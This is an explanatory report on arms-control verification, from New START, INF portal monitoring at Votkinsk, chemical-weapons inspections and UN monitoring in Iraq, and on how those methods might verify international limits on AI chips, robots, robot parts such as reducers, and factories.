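The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022. Russia refused and complained that Western travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage, which the United States denied. On 31 January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. He said Russia would still keep to the treaty's limits.

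Russia then stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own data in response. It also stopped sending most of its notifications on 1 June, according to The Washington Times (2023).

The United States lost its sources of information about Russia's nuclear forces in stages, so its assessments give some idea of what each source had contributed. Between 2020 and early 2023 it still received Russia's figures but could not send inspectors to check them. After that it had only its own satellites and other intelligence. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that in three consecutive reports the United States could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, particularly because inspectors had no access to Russian bases.

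Even so, the State Department said in January 2025 that it was confident Russia had not cheated on a large scale. It also judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it "by a small number" for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists says the finding of a possible small excess came from national technical means, not inspections.

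Inspections therefore seem to have mattered most for detecting small differences in warhead numbers. American intelligence could rule out hundreds of extra warheads without them, but could not distinguish, say, 1,540 from 1,560. A difference of 20 warheads has little military importance when each side has more than a thousand, but it matters politically because a government that cannot confirm compliance finds it harder to defend a treaty against critics.

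The American judgement also drew on years of earlier access, which will become less useful as Russia's forces change. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the negotiations, told CFR that the narrow range of intelligence estimates would become much wider. Commanders would then become more cautious and ask for more weapons. He also worried that experienced inspectors were no longer training their successors.

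### After the expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied.

American and Russian officials discussed New START in Abu Dhabi around the time it expired, and Axios reported that they had considered an informal six-month extension of its limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded that an informal extension was hard to imagine, but said both sides saw a need for early talks. On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

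Neither government can check this through the treaty's procedures, and the ban on interfering with each other's satellites has lapsed too. CFR warns that if an early-warning satellite failed or detected interference, analysts might now suspect that an attack had begun.

The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a multilateral treaty, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by Fakti.bg (2026). China argues that the United States and Russia should make large cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to estimates in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

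The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits, inspections or data exchanges. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had succeeded in avoiding a commitment to three-way nuclear negotiations. According to the Russian state outlet RT, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the day after the meeting that there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three.

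The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. By December 2026, formal negotiations on a successor to New START had not begun.

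## Has any agreement watched factories while they were producing?

From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants. Chemical weapons inspectors have visited ordinary industrial plants since 1997, and UN teams monitored much of Iraq's industry in the 1990s. But most arms-control treaties, like New START, have counted finished weapons, which is easier than following production and lets a government keep foreigners away from its factories.

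### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having or making ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The production ban was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

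The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. One of the few reliable differences was the length of the second stage inside the canister, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the American inspection agency's history of the treaty.

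The negotiators settled on portal monitoring, in which inspectors stationed permanently at a plant's gates check what leaves but don't follow the work inside. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, day and night, for up to 13 years. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Neither team could enter the plant it was watching.

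The Americans worked from a small compound about 50 yards from the main exit, beside the road and the railway line. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes round-the-clock shifts of a duty officer and three inspectors, with patrols along the 4.7 km perimeter. They could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a banned missile. They measured railcars that were large enough, and the treaty also let them X-ray these railcars to find the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

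The X-ray machine mattered because eight openings a year could easily miss a disguised missile. If 50 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 16 per cent chance of finding it. With five disguised missiles, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 60 per cent. X-raying every missile railcar would have checked all 50.

#### The X-ray dispute

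The Americans said the machine, called CargoScan, was ready in January 1990. Soviet officials objected to the arrangements for storing its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the inspectors scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem.

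On 9 March the Soviets took the railcar away without a scan, and sent two more out past the inspectors. The Americans had to rely on hand measurements, photographs and a look inside the first canister. James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to his Soviet counterpart. American and Soviet experts then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

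Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation. Its quick settlement fits UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), which concludes that resolving such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology.

#### Telling one warhead from three

Inspectors at the gate could not detect SS-20s that had left the plant before monitoring began. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that it might hide old SS-20s there in SS-25 canisters.

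An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors at these bases could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark measurements of both types of missile at Soviet bases. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister's reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings were.

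A 50 per cent tolerance was enough because the inspectors only needed to tell one warhead from three. A measurement this coarse presumably also revealed little about the warheads' design, which would have made it easier for the Soviets to accept.

#### Why the monitoring ended

The 1991 START treaty also used portal monitoring. At Votkinsk, the INF inspectors were looking for a banned missile, while the START inspectors were counting missiles that Russia was allowed to build. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and that analysts had trouble telling which vehicles carried missiles. Inspectors at the gate could count every missile and record its serial number.

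START gave the United States the right to monitor a second plant, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, but the two countries ended the monitoring there after five months in 1995. The DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the American agency that ran the inspections, notes that START did not allow X-rays. The INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001. Russia had just lost its right under START to monitor an American plant, because the United States had stopped making the missile that right covered. Americans stayed at Votkinsk for another eight years, but Russia had no monitors at an American plant during that time.

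Russia cited this imbalance in arguing against plant monitoring in New START, although Washington wanted to keep it, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). The last American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. The Washington Times (2009) reported that some Republicans in Congress warned that nothing could replace daily on-site monitoring.

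American officials thought they could manage without it. They had 15 years of records from START, and Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens a year for the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Critics replied that the United States would lose its own count of new missiles and have to rely on Russia's list of serial numbers. They were right about that, but at that rate of production, Russia would have gained only 60 or 70 extra missiles in a decade by secretly doubling its output.

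The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would probably not have seen it even if they had still been there, because a firm in Yekaterinburg had developed it. After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but it has since dropped that promise. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate range missile moratorium* points out that the promise never gave anyone the right to inspect.

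### Inspecting the chemical industry

Votkinsk was one plant with a few very large products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers thousands of plants whose products are mostly harmless. It bans chemical weapons but cannot ban their ingredients, because industry uses many of the same chemicals to make products such as plastics and pesticides. Its 193 members therefore sort chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

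The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its figures for 2024, from OPCW (2025), show how the effort varies with the risk:

| Type of site | What it handles | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents with hardly any civilian use, such as sarin | 28 | 11 | 21 |
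| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients and other dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Organic chemicals on none of the lists | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

The reporting threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. It is 100 grams a year for Schedule 1 chemicals and 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3. Other plants must report if they make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year. That threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are elements common in nerve and blister agents. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

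Companies report to their own governments, which combine the figures into a national declaration. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, a declaration of the past year's activity is due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year they cover. Inspectors can therefore compare a plant's activity with the plans its owner declared.

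The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 and other chemical plants largely at random, and a site that inspectors have already visited is less likely to come up again. The host gets five days' notice, and the inspectors normally have 24 hours on site. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but they rarely take samples for analysis. In 2024 they did so at six of the 200 sites.

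#### What the inspections find

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 and has not returned to its earlier level. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about 25 years to visit every site once.

The 200 inspections in 2024 raised no suspicion of weapons work, but they revealed a lot of poor paperwork. Inspectors asked for more information in the declaration in 108 cases, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Errors in declarations also led to three more trips to plants that were not subject to inspection.

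Trade records were worse. When one member exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, both should report the transfer. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them (70 per cent) had discrepancies. Most are probably clerical errors, but an inspector would have to pick out a deliberate diversion from among hundreds of them.

The Convention also provides for a stronger measure, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024, and none is known ever to have done so. A government that demands one risks public embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and it may face a similar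 demand in return.

#### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But the declaration left out a large part of the programme.

From 2014, OPCW inspectors raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and by the end of 2024 they had resolved only seven. Under questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times and admitted to another production facility, four research sites and six more warfare agents. The OPCW kept telling its members that the declaration was not accurate or complete, but it could not find what was missing while President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled access.

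Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The inspectors now think that more than 100 other places may have been connected to the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type of rocket used at Ghouta (Military Times, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, 2026).

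Even a cooperative government could lose track of evidence. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo and asked the Syrian authorities to leave them where they were. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw pieces at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders.

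In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 Syrian bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there under its supervision since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled and that 19 of the original 26 problems remain open.

Syria's case is weak evidence against the visits to commercial plants, since the hidden weapons were part of a military programme that its government never declared. It is more relevant to challenge inspections, which were meant for this kind of suspicion. Members had ten years of official warnings about Syria and still did not request one.

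### Watching Iraq's factories

Iraq could not refuse inspections so easily. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly further than 150 km. The inspectors who uncovered the hidden nuclear programme were also supposed to make sure that Iraq's factories did not start making such weapons again. The IAEA monitored nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, monitored the rest. Iraq accepted this long-term monitoring in November 1993.

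Iraq still needed its factories for civilian goods, and it could legally build short-range missiles. Inspectors therefore had to let production continue while checking that nobody used the same machines and engineers for something illegal.

The inspectors began with the equipment. Iraq had to declare machine tools, fermenters, chemical reactors and other dual-use equipment, and inspectors tagged important items so that they could recognise each one later. Cameras at some sites sent pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Inspectors also visited without notice to check that tagged machines were still in place and doing the work Iraq had declared. From 1996, both Iraq and the countries that supplied it had to report sales of dual-use goods, so inspectors could compare the reports and then look for the equipment in Iraq.

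Import records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had produced biological warfare agents, and inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam the following year.

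Smuggling was still possible. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq, and inspectors later recovered more from the Tigris.

#### How well did it work?

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. They then found that a missile Iraq had developed, the Al Samoud 2, had flown up to 183 km in tests. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision before the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

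After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons cited to justify the war. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, that it had destroyed most of its old ones in 1991, and that its ability to build a nuclear weapon had decayed since then. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of these programmes once sanctions ended.

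Iraq had largely disarmed, but it is hard to say how much the monitoring contributed, because sanctions also limited what Iraq could buy and bombing destroyed some of its factories. The inspectors never convinced the American and British governments, which still believed in 2003 that Iraq had a weapons programme. Outsiders had made the opposite mistake before 1991, when they missed a huge one.

The tags were useful only while inspectors could come back to check them. In October 2004 the IAEA told the Security Council that satellite pictures showed that whole buildings where it had monitored precision machines had been dismantled. It didn't know where the equipment had gone.

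### What each system cost, and who agreed to it

| | Missile plant gates | Chemical industry | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Outside the fence, with no entry to the plant | Inside declared plants, usually with days of notice | Inside declared and suspect sites, often without notice |
| Plants covered | One in each country under the INF Treaty | 5,072 open to inspection, 200 visited in 2024 | A few hundred |
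| Effort | Up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant | About 11 inspector-days for each visit | Inspectors based in Baghdad, with cameras, tags and aircraft |
| Consent | Mutual | Voluntary, by treaty | Imposed after a military defeat |

Portal monitoring was by far the most labour-intensive per plant. Thirty people at one gate for a year amount to 10,950 inspector-days, about five times the 2,223 that the OPCW used for all 200 of its industry inspections in 2024. Portal monitoring was also expensive. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, put the cost of INF inspections at about half the IAEA's budget at the time, which paid for safeguards at more than 900 facilities. The INF figure seems to include visits to missile bases as well as the two gates, so it cannot give an exact cost per plant.

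Glaser and Niemeyer also doubt that the method would work as well for small products, which are harder for a guard to detect than bulky missile stages. Because gate inspectors cannot see inside, a plant could also stockpile banned weapons and bring them all out at once.

Iraq's system came closest to following production itself, but its terms would be hard to repeat. Iraq accepted it under sanctions and the threat of force, and Iraqi oil money later paid for much of it. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Other governments fear the same kind of spying when foreigners ask to enter their factories. States that had a choice accepted either close monitoring of one plant or brief visits to a small share of many plants.

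## Which of these methods could be applied to robots, parts, chips and factories?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would apply these methods to chips and data centres, because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. One exception is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which governments also limit robots. Factories that make robots or weapons have received far less attention.

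### What the chip proposals borrow

Baker observes that every strong nuclear verification system replaced a weaker one. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, and American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips, with legal powers that would let states close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less.

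A government that wants to find hidden AI development could look for secret data centres or follow the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour following the chips, since developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites and a small site is easy to hide. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This combines a list like New START's with the IAEA's continuity of knowledge.

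Inspectors might also be able to verify the location of future chips without visiting them. A server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. The main weakness is that somebody who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

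In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate declared uses of chips from undeclared ones, much as the IAEA separates the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. To look for undeclared uses, they suggest "compute accounting", which resembles a nuclear material balance. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm declared work that used 6.9 million, the other 300,000, about 4 per cent, are unexplained, and the inspectors have to judge whether that would be enough for a forbidden training run.

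Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which need little preparation. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further. Satellite images have only a supporting role.

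The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

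This low limit would make the inspectors' job simpler, because anyone with a larger cluster of chips outside a monitored site would be breaking the agreement, whatever the chips were doing. Finding the cluster would still be hard. The draft relies on supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so this last tool may be less useful in practice than it appears.

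Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier, entering it in a registry, and adding custody records and random audits. He considers chips promising to track because many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 makers.

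All these proposals concern the training and use of AI models. The agreements that Baker and colleagues consider could include military limits, but inspectors would check models, data and code rather than weapons plants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let people keep using existing AI systems, so a company could let one run a robot factory without breaking any rule about chips. Chip monitoring might reveal the training of a more capable model, but it would reveal little about what a factory run by a permitted model was making.

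### Plan A's robot permits

"Plan A", a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, summarises its chip rules. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect.

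The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It expects that if one government hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them for military AI, that government would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how fast AI software improves, which is hard to predict.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the robot rules that come later in the Plan A scenario. Countries confine "AI-enabled industry" to special economic zones, monitored similarly to the data centres. They also agree to limit growth in total production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

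The zones would help with completeness for the same reason as the 16-chip limit. An AI-enabled factory outside a zone would be a violation whatever it made. But inspectors would still have to distinguish it from the many ordinary automated factories that would remain outside the zones.

The permits would also give companies a reason to cheat, because a firm that secretly built 5,000 robots would avoid about $1 billion in permit costs. Inspectors would have to worry about manufacturers hiding robots from their own governments, as well as about what a government might hide, which was the concern under New START.

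The AI Futures Project admits that its robot cap is unfinished. In a follow-up post, *Plan A* notes that chips can be compared by operations per second, but robots have no such natural measure. A limit on the number of robots would encourage companies to build larger ones, while a limit on total lifting capacity would still allow a great many small ones.

The project also hasn't worked out whether the United States and China should agree to limit AI-enabled "superweapons". A country that secretly broke such an agreement might gain a military advantage, but without one the two countries might end up in a catastrophic arms race. So even the proposal that goes furthest towards physical production has no settled plan for weapons factories.

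The LessWrong reviewer largely supports Plan A but thinks the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit based on population would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, see no straightforward way to regulate risky combinations of advanced AI and capable robots.

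### How many robots do companies make?

In April 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of robot production and of what might limit its growth. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give these figures for 2025:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (dog-like robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
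| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable. Output started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the factories. A target of 10 million a year is a useful test for verification because reaching it would require a large industry but wouldn't depend on robots building one another.

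### Counting the scarcest part

Material accountancy works best on something that every weapon needs and few people can make. Most robot parts can be made by many people. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them.

Denain and Rivière find that high-precision reducers are the scarcest part. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of them, of three main types:

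| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed for each humanoid | Humanoids this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | About 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The smallest number in the last column is the limit, so existing reducer plants could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

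If 1 per cent of a year's planetary reducers went missing, the 30,000 lost would be enough for 5,000 humanoids. Companies built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so a state that diverted those reducers could add nearly a third to that year's world output. To complete the robots, it would also need 20,000 cycloidal and 60,000 strain wave reducers. It would therefore have to divert parts from three supply chains in roughly the right proportions, and inspectors who kept accounts for all three could detect the diversion in any of them.

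But the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, at six planetary reducers each, used only about 96,000, or 3 per cent of a year's output. The 81,000 quadrupeds, at four each, used about 324,000. The remaining 86 per cent presumably went into other machines or into stock. Inspectors who watched only the robot makers would miss most of the places where reducers could go missing, so the accounts would have to cover the reducer makers and all their large customers.

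#### What the balance would look like

At a single plant, inspectors could use the same equation as the IAEA. For example, a robot factory might start the year with 20,000 planetary reducers and receive 600,000 more. It ships 95,000 humanoids, which contain 570,000 reducers, and reports that it scrapped 6,000 damaged reducers. According to the books, 44,000 should be left. If staff and inspectors count 41,000, then 3,000 are missing, enough for 500 humanoids.

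A shortfall of this size, half a per cent of what came in, could easily be measurement error at a plutonium plant, but people can count reducers exactly. The scrap figure also needs checking. If half of the 6,000 scrapped reducers were in good condition, the plant could have diverted another 3,000 while its books still balanced. Inspectors could require the plant to keep its scrap until they had seen it.

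Mistakes could still be common, as they are in declarations of chemical trade. Reducers would pass through distributors, repair shops and spare-parts stores, and some would come back under warranty. If honest errors came to 1 per cent of the supply, parts for 5,000 humanoids could go missing unnoticed among them. Better bookkeeping would reduce the errors, and serial numbers on reducers would help more, because inspectors could ask about a particular missing part instead of an unexplained total.

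#### Why reducers are easier to replace than plutonium

A state that wants a plutonium bomb cannot use steel instead or reduce the plutonium to almost nothing, but a robot's designer can choose how many reducers to use.

Some designers are using more actuators, the devices that move a robot's joints. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 in each hand. If other companies follow, each robot could need three times as many, and the missing parts in the example would then be enough for only about 1,700 humanoids.

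A designer who wanted to avoid inspection would use fewer of the parts that inspectors count. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots need not look like people and that simple actuators can do a lot under the control of a capable AI. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers. If a design needed three planetary reducers instead of six, the same 30,000 reducers would be enough for 10,000 robots, and a design with a different kind of joint might need none. Inspectors would have to base their calculations on the working design that needs the fewest reducers, and revise them whenever someone found a design that needed fewer.

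New suppliers are another problem. Reducer makers work to micrometre tolerances but don't need the clean rooms that chip makers do. Chinese companies are already entering the market and accepting low profits to win business from Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand for robots surged, they think output could grow by a factor of 10 to 30.

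At 30 times today's output, manufacturers would make 90 million planetary reducers a year, and the missing 1 per cent would be enough for 150,000 humanoids. A state could also set up an undeclared reducer workshop or take reducers from old industrial machines. Its declared suppliers' accounts would then show no loss.

Keeping accounts of reducers could work quite well over the next few years, while supply is limited. After that it would steadily become less effective, so an agreement would need to include other parts. Existing output of torque sensors (which measure force) and of high-resolution encoders (which measure position) would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Output of planetary roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million, and that of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière warn that these figures are probably underestimates, since manufacturers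 publish little about what they make.

### Registering robots and large drones

Governments could give robots serial numbers, as New START did for missiles and bombers, but first they would have to agree on what a robot is. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review finds no consensus on what defines one. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, a submission to an American trade investigation, counts dozens of types besides the familiar ones, including surgical machines and robotic arms that work alongside people.

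Too broad a definition would fill the register with harmless machines. The world makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners. If these counted towards Plan A's American cap of 80 million, households would use up a large share of it. The register would probably have to set thresholds, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and cover only mobile machines above a certain weight or lifting capacity.

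Thresholds need reviewing too. Plan A mostly leaves consumer computers alone, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that governments might have to cap production of consumer hardware, or require designs unsuitable for AI training, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. A robot agreement could similarly require a review if production of exempt small machines surged.

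Once a register exists, inspectors can pick an entry and ask to see the robot, or pick a robot and look for its entry. If 5,000 of 80 million entries were false, inspectors who picked entries at random would need to check about 48,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

Starting from the robot is more promising because most robots have to be used, often where people can see them, while a missile may spend years in a silo. If any robot without a valid number is illegal, police officers, customs staff and insurers could find violations during their ordinary work. This would do little about robots that a state kept in a closed military base, where inspectors would need their own access.

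Someone could copy a robot's identifying number, which was also a risk with missiles. A robot could carry a chip that proved its identity and rough location, as Scher and Thiergart propose for data centres. But the timing test locates only the chip, which a cheat could remove and leave elsewhere. Inspectors would need a tamper-evident seal between the chip and a part the robot can't work without.

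Notifications would also have to change. Factories that made 10 million humanoids a year would produce about 27,400 a day. If each robot required a separate notice, the factories would send about as many messages in a day as the United States and Russia exchanged over the life of New START. Computers could easily handle that number, but people could read only summaries. A more practical system would have factories report each shipment with a list of serial numbers and inspectors open a random sample of the crates.

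Large military drones would be a more familiar case, especially if states kept them at known bases and declared how many were at each. Inspectors could then arrive at short notice, ask how many drones were there and check the serial numbers, much as they did with bombers.

### Counting what leaves a plant

Unlike the missiles at Votkinsk, a humanoid robot fits in a van, and a factory could send it out in pieces. Gate inspectors would therefore have to scan almost every vehicle and also worry about staff carrying parts out in bags.

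Volume alone would not rule out monitoring at factory gates. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Each would ship 500,000 a year, or nearly one a minute around the clock. Scanners could count crates at that rate, and stationing 30 inspectors at each gate, as at Votkinsk, would require 600 people.

The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. The American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 robots a year at a humanoid factory, a figure that Denain and Rivière discount to 6,000. Making the same 10 million humanoids in plants of that size would take almost 1,700 plants and about 50,000 resident inspectors. Portal monitoring is realistic only if production stays in a few big plants, which is one argument for confining production to special zones.

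Gate inspectors would learn how many robots were leaving the factory and could check their serial numbers, but not what the robots were for, and somebody could attach a weapon at another site. The method would therefore suit an agreement limiting the total number of robots better than one limiting only armed robots.

A more serious gap is that inspectors at the gate would miss robots that never leave the factory. Forethought thinks the first autonomous robots may mostly make more robots, in which case a factory could put its own output to work on new production lines without shipping any. Inspectors should therefore also count the parts that go in. If reducers for 10,000 humanoids enter and only 2,000 humanoids come out, inspectors can ask to see the other 8,000. This works only while the plant buys its reducers, because a plant that made its own from steel bar would receive little that inspectors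 could use to estimate the number of robots.

### Measuring factories from above

Satellite analysts would look for floor space. At 6,000 robots a year, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory would make roughly 0.09 robots per square foot annually, similar to the 0.1 or so vehicles per square foot that car factories make. At that rate, manufacturers would need around 110 million square feet of factory, or about 10 square kilometres, to make 10 million humanoids a year.

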